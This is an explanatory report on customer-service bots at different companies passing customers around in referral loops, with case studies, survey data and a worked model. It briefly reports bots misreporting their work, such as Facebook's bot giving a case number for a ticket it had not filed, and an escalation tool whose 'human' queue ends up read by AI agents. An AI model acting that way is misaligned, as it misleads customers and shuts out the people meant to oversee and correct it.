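# Who answers when one automated system hands a person to another?

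## What does it mean for one bot to hand a customer to another?

Many companies now put a bot between their customers and their staff. A bot here is any automated system that deals with customers in words. It can be a recorded phone menu, a chat window that matches keywords, or an AI agent, which is a program built on a large language model that can write replies and take actions such as issuing refunds. A bot that cannot settle a case passes it to an employee or another bot, which may belong to a different company.

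Suppose a buyer orders a lamp for £140. The tracking page shows "delivered", but no lamp has come. The carrier's bot replies that only the sender can open a claim for a missing parcel, and gives a link to the seller. The seller's bot looks up the order, finds the same "delivered" status and gives a link to the carrier. The buyer then tries the card issuer, whose bot asks for proof that the seller has refused a refund. The seller's bot has not refused one, and when the buyer returns to it, it gives the carrier's link again. After four conversations, the buyer has neither the lamp nor a refund, nor the refusal the card issuer requires, and no employee of any of the three companies has looked at the case.

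A handoff occurs whenever one system passes a case to another. The buyer's handoffs form a referral loop because they have led back to a party the buyer already tried, and the case is still undecided.

### The parties

The deploying company is the company whose customers a bot serves. The lamp case has three, because the carrier, the seller and the card issuer each run their own bot. Each may also have a supplier, the company that sells or runs the bot software. In older examples from banking, JPMorgan Chase and TD Bank used chatbots from a firm called Kasisto, Citibank used chatbots from Interactions, and Capital One built its own, according to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which draws on data from 2022 and 2023. A dispute over one lamp can therefore also involve software from three suppliers the buyer has never heard of.

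The supplier provides the bot's functions, and the company that deploys it chooses which to use and decides what the bot may promise, whether it can reach an employee, and what happens when a customer asks for one. The company has no such control over the second company's bot, which follows that company's rules and reads its records. The buyer deals with the seller and the card issuer, but the carrier may regard the seller as its customer and the buyer as only a delivery address.

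### Referral, transfer and delegation

Handoffs differ in who passes on the details of the case and how much of that information reaches the second bot. Most of what is known about this comes from suppliers' documentation and design papers, which show what the software can do but not how often companies set it up that way.

In a referral, the bot tells the customer to go elsewhere and the customer takes the case there. The next bot receives only what the customer remembers, has saved and is willing to type again. Every handoff in the lamp example is a referral, which is why each bot started with no information about the case.

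A company may consider a case escalated when its bot has only given the customer a link. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool companies use to build their own bots, has a built-in "Escalate" topic that runs when a customer asks for a person. According to Microsoft's documentation, in a bot created directly in Copilot Studio, this topic only shows a simple message by default. The builder can edit the message to include a web address or instructions for emailing support, or can add a separate step that connects the customer to an employee. A customer who types "talk to agent" may therefore get a link. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into automatic checks, uses a stricter test for escalation. A reply passes if it connects the user to a live employee, opens a ticket for a human specialist or promises that a person will make contact. Giving a phone number, an email address or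 a general support link does not count.

When the system transfers a customer, it also passes on the case file. According to Microsoft, if the connecting step is in place, the receiving employee gets the full conversation history and a set of labelled facts, including the last topic, the customer's last phrase, the language and an optional private note. A little information can still be lost, because when two topics have stored facts under similar names, the software puts forward the most recent one.

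The larger limit is that a file can move only between systems that someone has connected. If Copilot Studio does not already connect to a support system, Microsoft tells builders to write their own adapter to relay and convert the messages. A seller might do that for its own call centre, but it has much less reason to do it for a carrier's claims desk, and the carrier would have to give it access.

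What should the file contain? *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a minimum:

- the original goal, word for word
- what the system has done, what it tried without success, and where things stand
- the reason for escalating, with the evidence
- enough saved state to resume without starting again
- suggested next steps, labelled as suggestions

In the case of the missing lamp, the record of failed attempts would matter most. An employee who could see that the carrier had already sent the buyer back to the seller would have no excuse for suggesting the carrier again.

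An employee who receives a complete file may still not read it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) compares Copilot Studio with Intercom's Fin and Salesforce's Agentforce. All three can give the receiving employee the conversation history or a summary of it, but the paper finds no evidence in any of them that the employee has understood the case. One proposed remedy is to require the receiver to accept the case explicitly. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an employee going off shift proposes a handoff with a summary, the next action and any obstacles, and the tasks transfer only when the other person accepts. Acceptance does not prove understanding, but it makes clear whose case it is.

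Bots inside one company also transfer customers to each other. OpenAI's developer guide *Handoffs* gives the example of a support app with separate agents for order status, refunds and common questions. The agent taking over sees the entire conversation by default, as OpenAI notes in its code, but a developer can filter out parts of it.

In a delegation, one AI agent gives another a task and waits for the result, while the customer keeps talking to the first. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes this as a manager calling on specialists, where the manager "keeps ownership of the reply". Terms vary, however. In Docker's *Handoff Tool*, the "transfer_task" command hands out a sub-task and collects the result, so it is a delegation as defined here, while "handoff" moves the whole conversation to another agent.

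Delegation can cross from one company to another, and software makers have agreed on a format for it. Google published Agent2Agent, or A2A, in April 2025, and its version 1.0 became final in March 2026. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) explains that the delegating agent sees a card stating what the other agent can do and how to reach it, an identifier for the task, the task's current state (working, waiting for input, completed, failed, rejected and so on), and whatever the task produces. The other agent's tools, memory and plan are hidden by design. If the seller's agent delegates "find this parcel" to the carrier's agent and gets back "completed: delivered", it cannot tell from this whether anyone checked the driver's location or whether the carrier's agent merely repeated the tracking entry that the buyer disputes. Ghumare counts more than 150 organisations that support A2A, but this figure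 does not measure how many customer cases have been settled through it.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) define delegation as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. They warn that as a delegation chain (the sequence of people and systems through which authority passes) grows longer, an agent may act as "an unthinking router", forwarding any request that breaks no hard rule. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) borrows its model from contract law and would let the person who delegates set conditions, an expiry date and a maximum length for the chain.

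*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership from delegation, which the DeepMind definition combines. Ownership ties an agent to the human responsible for it, while delegation only gives the agent a right to act for a limited time. In the paper's example, Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission expires at the end of that period, and Alice is recorded separately as the accountable owner. This distinction is safer for customer service. A company can give a bot the power to refund £140, but whether it can also give the bot accountability depends on what accountability is.

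### The parts of accountability

Of the many scholarly definitions of accountability, the one that fits best here comes from Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he treats it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but he allows the actor to be an organisation as well as an individual, so the definition can be applied to companies with little difficulty.

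It breaks down into who answers, to whom, for what, and with what consequence, and each part is difficult to settle in the lamp case. A bot can supply information about the order, but it loses nothing if the judgement goes against it, so a company or someone in it has to answer. The buyer can ask questions but has little leverage beyond a bad review. A court has more, and so does an ombudsman, an official who examines complaints. Bovens counts ombudsmen as forums even though many cannot impose formal sanctions, because they can be very effective at getting redress. Whoever answers has to explain why nobody decided about the £140, rather than the tone or accuracy of any single reply. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences is enough, and that without it the actor is only volunteering information.

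A customer needs a mistake corrected as well as explained. Accountability here therefore means a duty to explain and correct an outcome, owed to someone who can ask questions and impose consequences. An accountability gap is a harmful outcome for which nobody with the power to correct it can be made to answer.

Responsibility is closely related to accountability. Dutch has separate words for them, *verantwoordelijkheid* for responsibility and *verantwoording* for accountability, and Bovens (2007) points out in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* that both come from the verb for answering. In everyday use, responsibility often concerns what someone has yet to do. Before anything has gone wrong, the carrier is already responsible for bringing the lamp. Accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what has already happened, and starts when someone asks what became of the lamp.

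Legal liability is narrower, covering only the consequences that courts impose under legal standards. A company can pay compensation without anyone there explaining what happened, and an employee may have to justify a decision to a manager even if it broke no law.

Good service is easily confused with accountability, and some scholars have defined accountability as high quality, low cost and courtesy. Bovens rejects such broad definitions because they turn the word into general praise and make it hard to establish whether anyone is accountable. The seller's bot may have answered within two seconds, politely and in the buyer's own language. A brusque claims handler who takes a week to refuse the refund gives worse service, but is far more accountable if the refusal is in writing, gives the reason and says where to appeal. Openness isn't enough for accountability either. The buyer can check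 the tracking page at any hour but can't question anyone there.

### Reaching a person who can decide

The usual answer to these problems is to put a human in the loop, meaning a person who must act before an automated process can finish. Many arrangements called "human in the loop" don't require this. In one procedure from *CHAP*, an automated support agent that is unsure which of two orders a customer wants to cancel asks an employee, then uses a default if no answer comes in time. That may be sensible for a small ambiguity, but it allows the process to finish without a person acting.

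Even a person who does act may lack the authority to decide the case. Suppose the buyer phones the seller and reaches an employee, who sees the same "delivered" status and reads out the same sentence about contacting the carrier. The employee can't issue a refund and has nobody to ask for one, so the dispute remains unresolved. The CFPB similarly compared chatbots with "highly scripted representatives", since either may fail to recognise a dispute unless the customer happens to use the right words.

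A field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, shows a stronger arrangement and some of its limits. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. An AI agent handled some standard cases, each under a designated worker who could take over the chat and remained responsible for completing it. This role involved much more than reading a script, though workers did follow decision trees that set out responses and recommended actions for common situations. Their effort also varied. When the software had escalated a chat because the customer was frustrated, workers sent fewer messages and were less active in looking for information or offering solutions.

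Across all the chats, 43% led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. People handled the great majority of the chats from start to finish, and the AI agent made little difference to the rate. The figure shows, on a large scale, that a conversation with a person often doesn't end the matter. It is not a rate of referral loops, because it includes the chats handled entirely by people and because customers may come back for reasons unrelated to the worker's authority.

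Some data protection rules on automated decisions depend on whether a human is really involved, so the law has had to define real involvement. In draft guidelines from 2017, EU regulators proposed that the reviewer must be "someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision" and must assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes a similar position in draft guidance from 2026. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary, the person needs real authority, must understand the basis of the automated output and must be able to override it. The ICO (2026) also reports evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently.

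These rules concern decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and a missing lamp may well not qualify, but their test is still useful here. The employee with the script fails it for lack of authority. A manager who could approve the refund but can't see the buyer's earlier conversations lacks the facts, and losing those facts is how a referral does harm. Employees also have no authority over other companies, so the seller's manager cannot make the carrier search its depot, and the card issuer's staff cannot make the seller send another lamp. Still, one person at the seller who can read the file and approve £140 would be enough to end the loop.

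## Which cases are documented, and how common are they?

No published count of referral loops between companies seems to exist. The evidence is a handful of first-person accounts, complaints that customers sent to a US regulator, a long record of disputes over credit reports, and surveys about customer service bots in general. The accounts and complaints show that companies do pass people around this way, and how it goes wrong. But they come from people angry enough to write, so they can't show how often it happens.

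### The lost ebike

The fullest account is *My Ebike Delivery Went Missing* (WIRED, 2026), by Dillon Thompson, a writer in Atlanta. He and his fiancée bought two ebikes, and his went missing while FedEx had it. He spent nearly three months trying to get help from five organisations.

| Party | Bots | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedEx | AI agents on the phone, which often ignored his requests for a person, and an automated email about his claim | None mentioned | FedEx confirmed that the bike was missing and told him to ask the shipper for the money |
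| Seller | An online chatbot, which he got round by phoning | One employee | The seller persuaded FedEx to refund the shipping, about a tenth of what he had spent |
| Bank and card company | Long exchanges with bots at both | One employee, at the end | The employee said they couldn't help, because the loss had happened at FedEx |
| Atlanta police | A bot that took details for a missing-property report | An operator who phoned him back | He missed the call, and ringing back led to the bot again |

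Thompson was still out about $1,700 when he wrote. None of the people he reached could settle the case. The seller's employee did the most, taking his side with FedEx, but got back only the shipping fee. Thompson doesn't say why the seller could not refund the bike or send another. The employee at the end of the bank and card enquiries could offer only a reason for refusing. The police could look for the bike, but it wasn't their job to make anyone pay for it.

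This comes close to a referral loop. FedEx sent Thompson to the seller, the seller went back to FedEx for him, and the bank and card enquiries ended with FedEx getting the blame. Only the first of these was strictly a referral. The case was not wholly undecided either, since FedEx had dealt with the claim and each company had in effect decided that somebody else should pay.

Thompson's account is stronger than most because he asked FedEx and the police for comment. FedEx sent a general statement that complex situations need "human care". The police confirmed that anyone returning their call reaches the bot, but corrected his account by adding that they had sent an officer to his home on the day he missed the call, which he had not known. Even a careful customer's account can leave out something the other party did, because the customer sees only one side of the case.

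More contact with people at FedEx might not have helped. In *What Happens When A Brand Fails To Deliver On Its Basic Promise*, Schiff describes ordering refrigerated fertility medicine on a Friday for delivery to a FedEx shop the next morning. The driver arrived at 9:26, about half an hour before the shop opened, photographed the locked door and logged a failed attempt. FedEx's system then moved the delivery to Monday. Schiff spent four hours trying to get this changed and spoke to at least six representatives, including managers, but could not find anyone able to redirect the parcel, even though everyone she needed worked for the same company.

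### The phone that was never lost

In a dispute involving T-Mobile and the insurer Assurant, a wrong database entry did more damage than any referral. A columnist for Asia Times paid $18 a month for Assurant to cover the phones on his T-Mobile plan. When a relative lost one, Assurant's website would not take a claim without a one-time password, which it sent to the lost phone. A pop-up chat on the site told him to use another phone on the account. He used his own, and Assurant's system then treated his phone as the missing one. It charged him a $250 deductible and sent him a replacement for the phone he still had.

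He rang Assurant, which apologised, charged him a second $250 for the right replacement and promised to refund the first. Ten days after he had first tried to file the claim, his own phone stopped connecting. He spent two hours on the line with T-Mobile before someone there worked out that Assurant had blocked his SIM card because its records still listed the phone as lost. An Assurant employee told him that unblocking it would take up to three business days, and her supervisor would not speed it up. A supervisor at T-Mobile hung up when he asked to record the call. His phone still had no service when he wrote.

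Much of this dispute involved people. The claim form was automated, and so, it seems, was the step that turned a false loss report into a blocked SIM card. The columnist thought the pop-up chat was a bot, but he gives no proof. After that, he dealt with employees at both companies. T-Mobile's employees could find the cause but had to leave the fix to Assurant, whose employees could only tell him to wait. T-Mobile was right to send him to Assurant, so he wasn't in a loop. The problem was that an employee had acknowledged the mistake ten days earlier, but the false report still went through the system.

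The column dates from 2023 at the earliest, because it mentions the New York lawyers whose AI-written brief cited invented cases. T-Mobile's phone lines may work differently now. Shibu reports in *‘There Were a Lot of Naysayers’* that AI takes half of the company's customer calls, so a customer with the same problem today might go through more bots before reaching anyone who could trace the block.

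### Six agents at one company

An Xfinity customer had at least as much trouble with bots, but his case stayed inside one company and ended with someone who could fix it. He described it in *Hallucinating Customer Service Hell*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. He could not connect a $125 device he had bought to extend his home wifi. He dealt with five agents by phone and was sure most of them were bots. Several asked him for the same information all over again. One read out its progress from 30% to 80% without saying what it was doing, and then the call dropped. Another promised a repair within the hour, but the repair did not work. The fifth offered him a visit from a technician.

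The technician came a few days later, found a weak signal on the line to the house and installed a new router. He also found that the extender was defective and recommended a cheaper one from Google. The handoffs between agents had eventually produced an appointment, but nothing else. Xfinity was responsible for the line, the router and the technician, so it could repair the connection without another company's consent. In Thompson's case, nobody he reached could commit both FedEx's money and the seller's.

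The post also shows how easily a customer can misjudge a bot. When he went to return the extender, a sixth agent told him to take the box to UPS without a label. He assumed the bot had made this up. Two readers then told him that UPS can scan the barcode on the equipment, so the bot may have been right, though he remained sceptical.

Customers can be wrong about whether they are dealing with a bot. PhoneArena's *T-Mobile tells stunned subscriber that T-Force reps are human, not AI* describes how T-Mobile had to explain that its support team of last resort consists of people. A customer's claim that a contact was automated is therefore a guess unless the company confirms it. Thompson had confirmation from the police that their phone line was automated. The Xfinity customer's only evidence was odd pauses, repeated sentences and an agent that would not say where it was.

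### When the next stop is a journalist

Some of the most famous bot failures involve little or no handoff. In January 2024, a bot at the parcel company DPD called itself useless and DPD the worst delivery firm in the world (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). This incident is not evidence that companies repeatedly pass customers from one automated system to another.

In a case from Washington State, Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes videos about the outdoors, could not get paid for his work on Facebook until the name on his page matched his legal name. KIRO 7's *A customer service bot said it filed this man’s help ticket* reports that he argued with Facebook's bot for days and received a case number for a ticket that, according to the bot's later messages, had never been created. The name change went through about a month after the problem began, while the television station was interviewing him. Fisk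 Bennett credited the station, though the timing may have been a coincidence.

ChatGPT has been referring people with tech support problems to journalists. In October 2026, *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems* (Koebler, 2026) described dozens of AI-written emails asking the news site for help, all received within a few months. One came from a man in Russia who had lost 13 years of Instagram photos when Meta, the owner of Instagram, banned his account. He had been through Meta's appeals process before he asked ChatGPT what else to try, and it suggested journalists and drafted the email. Neither party to the dispute runs ChatGPT, and the journalists had no power to decide the case.

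Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is giving people bizarre advice* tried to reproduce the effect. Its writer told ChatGPT that she was locked out of Instagram and, in a separate test, that her iPhone was stuck in emergency mode. Both times ChatGPT gave ordinary troubleshooting steps and never mentioned a newsroom. But her prompts described new problems with every official route still open, while the man in Russia had already exhausted his. A fair test of the referral would have to tell ChatGPT that the company had already refused to help.

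### Complaints to the CFPB

The CFPB's 2023 report on chatbots quotes eight of the complaints the agency has collected about banks, lenders and credit bureaus, dated from June 2020 to January 2023. Several of these customers describe what the report calls "doom loops", in which a bot repeats itself and the customer can't reach an employee. Most of these loops involve only one company each.

A complaint from October 2022 does cross that boundary. A customer was refinancing a mortgage, but the mortgage company could not get the customer's credit report because it appeared to be frozen. The customer logged in to their account with the company that held the report (the CFPB has removed its name) and saw that the report was "unlocked and unfrozen". An automated phone line confirmed this, but the mortgage company still could not get the report. For two weeks the customer and the mortgage company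 called to find out why, and neither reached a person. The complaint ends with the refinancing on hold.

In this case, two companies' systems gave different answers about the same file, and no one at the company that held it was available to say which was right. Nobody had sent the customer back and forth between the companies. Employees at the mortgage company were working on the case and wanted it to succeed, but they could not lift a freeze on another company's records. The mortgage company also fared no better on the phone than the customer, though one might expect a business to have a better number to call.

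The other complaints show how a bot can shut out people who need to dispute something. In 2020, a person received a debt collection notice for a debt they said they did not owe. The phone line asked for account details, and the chat kept telling them to log in. They had no account, which was why they were disputing the debt. In July 2022, a credit card customer complained that the virtual assistant kept sending them in circles when they tried to pay a bill on the day it was due. They expected a late fee as a result.

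In January 2023, a bank customer complained about the handling of a disputed transaction. A chat agent had promised to open the dispute and credit the account within 48 hours. A second agent found that the first had not done so and made the same promise. By the time of the complaint, the customer was talking to a third. The complaint refers only to "agents", so it is unclear whether they were bots or employees reading from a script.

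Eight quotations, even from a regulator, can't show how common these cases are. According to the CFPB, more than 98 million people in the US used a bank's chatbot in 2022. The agency reported that complaints about chatbots were growing but did not give a total.

Retelling can make such cases look more numerous and more certain. *„Nu am cont. Cum să mă loghez?”* ("I have no account. How do I log in?"), a Romanian article on HotNews.ro, presents the same complaints as coming from a recent report. In its version, the credit card customer had a penalty and a late-payment mark the next day, but the original complaint contained these only as predictions.

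### The credit report disputes

Companies' systems have been passing disputes over US credit reports to one another since long before AI agents existed, and these disputes are the best-documented cases. Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect information from lenders and debt collectors about who has paid their debts. Other lenders, landlords and some employers rely on this information. A consumer who finds a mistake can dispute it with the bureau, which by law has 30 days to conduct a reasonable investigation.

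The bureaus built a system called e-OSCAR to pass these disputes on to lenders. It is not a bot, because consumers don't talk to it, but it does perform a handoff. In *Automated Injustice Redux*, Wu, Best and Mancini (2019) describe how it worked when their organisation, the National Consumer Law Center, first investigated in 2009. If a thief had opened a card in someone's name and the victim sent a bureau a police report, a worker there picked a two- or three-digit code for the type of dispute and added at most a line or two of text. The same four or five codes covered more than 80% of disputes. The bureau did not forward the police report. The lender compared the form with its own records, which still showed the debt because the mistake had come from them. It replied that the information was correct, and the bureau accepted that answer.

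As in the lamp case, both companies rely on the record that the consumer disputes. Here, though, the bureau, rather than the consumer, takes the case to the other company. That spares the victim a second conversation, but evidence can be lost on the way without the victim knowing.

People work at both ends of e-OSCAR. Wu and colleagues report that workers at the bureaus did not examine documents, contact consumers or use any discretion. At the lenders' end, an e-OSCAR release notice mentions users with an "ACDV Responder Role" (the ACDV is the electronic dispute form), but it doesn't show how much they investigate. Wu and colleagues' findings date from 2009 and come from the National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for consumers. Its 2019 update found that the main problems remained after several reforms.

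In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a bureau's investigation must go beyond repeating what the lender tells it. The court called such repetition "parroting", and Wu and colleagues use the same word for the practice they found more than a decade later.

The number of complaints is very large and hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues counted about 285,000 complaints to the CFPB about the three credit bureaus between July 2011 and their 2019 report. The National Consumer Law Center (2021) told Congress that complaints about credit reporting had doubled in a year. By 2025 the annual figure had reached 5 million, according to the center's *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026).

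The bureaus attributed the earlier rise to credit repair firms, which file disputes for paying clients, but the Center told Congress there was no evidence for this. Either way, the number of complaints doesn't show how many people were caught in a loop, because some of the 5 million may have been complaining for the first time and others may have had no error in their file. A 2012 Federal Trade Commission study is a better guide to errors. It verified mistakes in the reports of one in five consumers, and for one in 20 the mistake was serious enough to mean being refused credit or charged more for it. These figures show how many people had something to dispute, but not how many of them got stuck.

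Some consumers who complained to the federal regulator about a credit bureau were sent back to that bureau. When the CFPB receives certain complaints about a bureau, it forwards them to the bureau, which must review them and report back. The CFPB (2022) found that the bureaus were not responding when they suspected that a third party had helped to write the complaint, and that they relied on "speculative criteria" to decide this. Many consumers therefore got no response to the issues they had raised, which could include errors they had already disputed with the bureau without success.

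The CFPB sued Experian on 7 January 2025, alleging that the company had not properly investigated disputes and had failed to delete information it could not verify, according to a summary by the law firm Cento Law. The same month, the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million over its handling of disputes. In National Consumer Law Center's *Honda Auto Finance also ordered to pay $12.8 million*, Chi Chi Wu, the lead author of both *Automated Injustice* reports, welcomed the order against what she called a "Kafka-esque automated system".

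By June 2026 the National Consumer Law Center had described the CFPB as sidelined by the Trump administration and called on the states to take over. It also criticised federal courts for excusing the credit bureaus when a dispute counts as "legal" rather than factual. In a Florida case, the bureau and the card lender refused to remove a debt even though the thief had pleaded guilty, and the court excused both. States have acted before. In 2015, 32 state attorneys general reached a settlement with the bureaus over disputes and mixed-up files. California's financial regulator has also been considering whether firms that provide consumer reports must register and report to it, and the National Consumer Law Center (2026) sent it comments in February.

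### What the surveys measured

Surveys reach far more people than the first-person accounts, but their questions aren't about handoffs between automated systems. The largest, by the data firm Qualtrics, covered 20,000 people. KIRO 7 reports that nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, a failure rate nearly four times that for AI use in general. KIRO 7 doesn't date the survey or give the question's wording. A customer who saw no benefit may have been stuck in a loop, received a wrong answer or just had a slow chat. Someone who got a refund after being stuck in a loop might still say the bot had helped.

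Thompson cites a May 2026 report on consumers in the US, the UK and Canada, in which 59% said AI customer service agents frustrated them and 85% said they would rather speak to a real person. The second figure measures what people prefer rather than what happened to them. An older survey, which the CFPB cites from a December 2022 Forbes article, found that 80% of people who had used a chatbot felt more frustrated afterwards and 78% had needed a person after the bot failed. There is little reason to treat the drop from 80% to 59% as an improvement, because the CFPB doesn't give the older survey's sample size, the questions differ, and the respondents probably do too.

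The research firm Gartner asked about resolution, which is more relevant here. In figures it published in 2023, chatbots resolved 17% of billing disputes and 58% of returns or cancellations. The figures are dated, since most of those bots could not issue a refund or write their own replies, but the gap is still informative. A return usually follows a rule that the seller has already set, while a billing dispute requires the company to accept that its records may be wrong, often after hearing from someone else. Thompson and the identity theft victims ran into trouble with cases of this sort. Even so, the 83% of billing disputes that the bots didn't resolve may include many that an employee settled a few minutes later.

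None of these surveys counts referrals from one company to another, and the published cases don't show how common they are. FedEx, for example, delivers more than 15 million packages a day in the US, and Schiff gives its on-time rate for a recent peak season as 95.3%. If that rate held all year, roughly 700,000 packages a day would be late. If one late package in 10,000 led to a referral loop, there would be about 70 new loops a day. At one in a million, there would be fewer than one a day. One would expect to see a few articles a year in either case.

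### How a study could count referral loops

A study would have to follow cases instead of conversations, because each company in a dispute sees only its own chats and may well record them all as finished. The researchers would start with everyone who reports a certain problem to one company during a set period. The problem could be a parcel marked as delivered that never came. If they sampled people who later complained instead, they would miss those whose case went smoothly and those who gave up.

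They would then stay in touch with each customer until someone made a decision or a time limit ran out. A month would be too short, given that Thompson's case was still open after nearly three. For each contact they would need to note:

- which company it was with, and whether a bot or an employee answered
- what the customer asked for and what they were told
- where they were sent next, if anywhere
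- whether the person or bot could have granted the request

The main result would be the number of cases with a referral loop, divided by the number in which the customer had to deal with at least two companies.

The companies would have to help, since customers can't always tell who is answering. FedEx (2026) announced in February that sellers can put its AI-powered tracking answers in their own websites and apps, under their own names. A buyer may think the seller has independently confirmed the delivery, when the answer comes from FedEx's system. A study that relied on the buyer's description would count the seller and FedEx as two sources that agree, when there was only one.

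The sample size needed depends on how rare loops are. If they occur in 5% of cases involving two or more companies, following 1,000 such cases would normally estimate the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. If they occur in one in 500, the same sample would contain two loops on average, with roughly a one-in-seven chance of containing none. In that case, researchers would do better to start with the disputes most likely to go wrong.

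They would also need a comparison with cases that people handle from the start, because loops can occur without bots. In *AI doesn't have to be very good to displace humans*, Luu describes trying to get a dentist's office and a hospital system to sort out a problem between them. The dentist's office was willing, but the hospital system repeatedly refused to talk to it before giving way. In worse cases, Luu writes, both offices insist that the other must make contact first, and nothing happens. Without a comparison group, a study could show that loops are common but not whether bots make them more common.

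Researchers could get quicker results by staging disputes, with volunteers who report a prepared problem and follow every instruction. The companies would have to agree beforehand, because claiming for a parcel that isn't lost would otherwise be fraud. The volunteers would also have to start some cases after a refusal, the stage that the Tom's Guide tests missed.

Part of the data already exists for credit reports, including a count of cases, which nobody has for lost parcels. An e-OSCAR notice announces a report on accounts that have been through the dispute system more than once in 120 days. The report matches disputes by Social Security number and account number, and gives the share of disputes that are repeats, the number of consumers who have them, and the average number per account. The totals might include someone who disputes a debt with all three bureaus in the same week, and would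 leave out anyone who gives up after one refusal. Researchers would have to separate first attempts from returns, then ask a sample of the consumers what happened in between.

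## How does a circle form when every bot follows its rules?

Customers can be sent in a circle even when every bot works correctly, because each company can write a reasonable rule about where to send certain customers without knowing where the other companies' rules will send them next. Customers' accounts show parts of this from the outside, but no group of companies seems to have published records that show a whole circle. The explanation therefore rests on reasoning about rules, one unverified account from inside an organisation, news reports, suppliers' own pages and a few official audits.

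### Companies as points, rules as arrows

The handoffs between companies form what mathematicians call a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each company is a point, and an arrow runs from one company to another when the first company's bot has a rule that sends a certain kind of customer to the second. The customer follows the arrows until somebody decides the case or the customer gives up.

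In the lamp case, one arrow runs from the seller to the carrier and another runs straight back. A third runs from the card issuer to the seller. The seller and the carrier therefore form a circle of two, and the card issuer sends people into it. A small change to the carrier's rule would produce a circle of all three:

| Company | Rule for a parcel marked "delivered" | Reason for the rule |
|---|---|---|
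| Seller | Send the buyer to the carrier | The carrier knows where its driver went |
| Carrier | Send a buyer who wants money back to the card issuer | The carrier never took the buyer's payment |
| Card issuer | Send the buyer to the seller, unless the seller has already refused a refund | The seller should have a chance to put things right |

A manager who read any one of these rules would probably approve it. Someone would have to read all three together to see the circle, and nobody is assigned to do that.

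The card issuer's rule lets a buyer out of the circle if they bring a refusal from the seller, but the seller's bot has no rule for issuing one.

If every company in a group refers a certain kind of case to another company in the group, any customer who keeps following the referrals will end up back at a company they have already tried. With three companies, this happens by the fourth contact. A larger group only delays it. At least one company therefore has to decide such cases itself, and even that may not be enough. If the card issuer in the original lamp case refunded everyone who asked, a buyer who kept following the seller's and carrier's links to each other would never reach the issuer.

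### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, Company A refers customers to B, B refers them to C, and C refers them back to A. At each company, the bot settles 10% of the cases it receives, 20% of customers give up, and the other 70% go on to the next company. No employee is involved. Settling a case means deciding it, whether or not the customer likes the decision.

Let *s* be the chance that a customer's case is ever settled. There is a 10% chance that the first bot settles it, and a 70% chance that the customer moves on to the next company. Since the three companies are alike, the chance from there is *s* again:

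*s* = 0.10 + 0.70*s*

0.30*s* = 0.10

*s* = 1/3

The average number of contacts, *n*, works in the same way. Every case takes at least one contact, and 70% of customers start again at the next company:

*n* = 1 + 0.70*n*

*n* = 1/0.30 ≈ 3.3

Customers make an average of 3.3 contacts each. The bots settle a third of the cases, and the other two thirds of customers give up. About 34% of customers (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) are caught in a referral loop, meaning they are sent back to the company where they started.

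The containment rate is the share of contacts that end without reaching a paid employee. All three companies report 100%.

The share of cases settled depends on how the settlement rate compares with the rate at which customers give up. Here, the bots settle 10% of cases at each company and 20% of customers give up, so a third of cases are eventually settled. If customers were more patient and only 10% gave up at each company, the bots would settle half the cases, but customers would make five contacts on average.

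Now suppose that company A has its staff review every case its bot would have referred, and that they settle half of them. Company A then settles 45% of the cases it receives (10% by bot and 35% by staff), loses 20% and refers 35%. B and C stay as they were. Writing *a*, *b* and *c* for the chance of settlement from each starting point gives three equations:

*a* = 0.45 + 0.35*b*

*b* = 0.10 + 0.70*c*

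*c* = 0.10 + 0.70*a*

Substituting the third equation into the second gives *b* = 0.17 + 0.49*a*. Substituting that into the first gives *a* = 0.5095 + 0.1715*a*, so *a* = 0.5095/0.8285, or about 61%. Customers who start at A now need 1.9 contacts on average instead of 3.3. Those who start elsewhere also benefit, because some of them reach A's staff. Their chance of a settlement rises from 33% to 47% if they start at B, and to 53% if they start at C, which refers people straight to A.

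Company A's containment rate falls from 100% to 30% because its staff now handle 70% of its contacts. B and C still report 100%, even though A's staff are settling some of the cases that B and C passed on. A would rank last of the three by containment.

In the algebra, a bot has the same chance of settling a case each time the customer comes back. But a real bot that applies the same rule to the same record will probably give the same answer. If nobody settles anything on a return visit, the bots alone settle 22% of cases, and adding A's staff raises this to 51% for customers who start at A. The staff make a large difference under either assumption.

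### How an escalation path loses its human end

Company A's staff can help only if the cases reach them. In *The Escalation Path That Routes Back to the Agent* (June 2026), Tian Pan, who writes about AI agents, described an organisation where cases apparently didn't reach staff. Pan does not name the organisation, and nobody seems to have verified the account.

The organisation had an AI agent that could call a tool named "escalate_to_human" when it was unsure. The tool opened a ticket in a queue in Zendesk, a program for managing support requests, and the agent told the customer that a specialist would follow up. At launch, people read that queue. The support team later added a triage agent, a second AI agent that sorted incoming tickets and closed the easy ones, to keep response times down. It passed tickets it could not resolve to a specialist agent. If the specialist agent was unsure,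 it called "escalate_to_human", which opened a ticket in the same queue.

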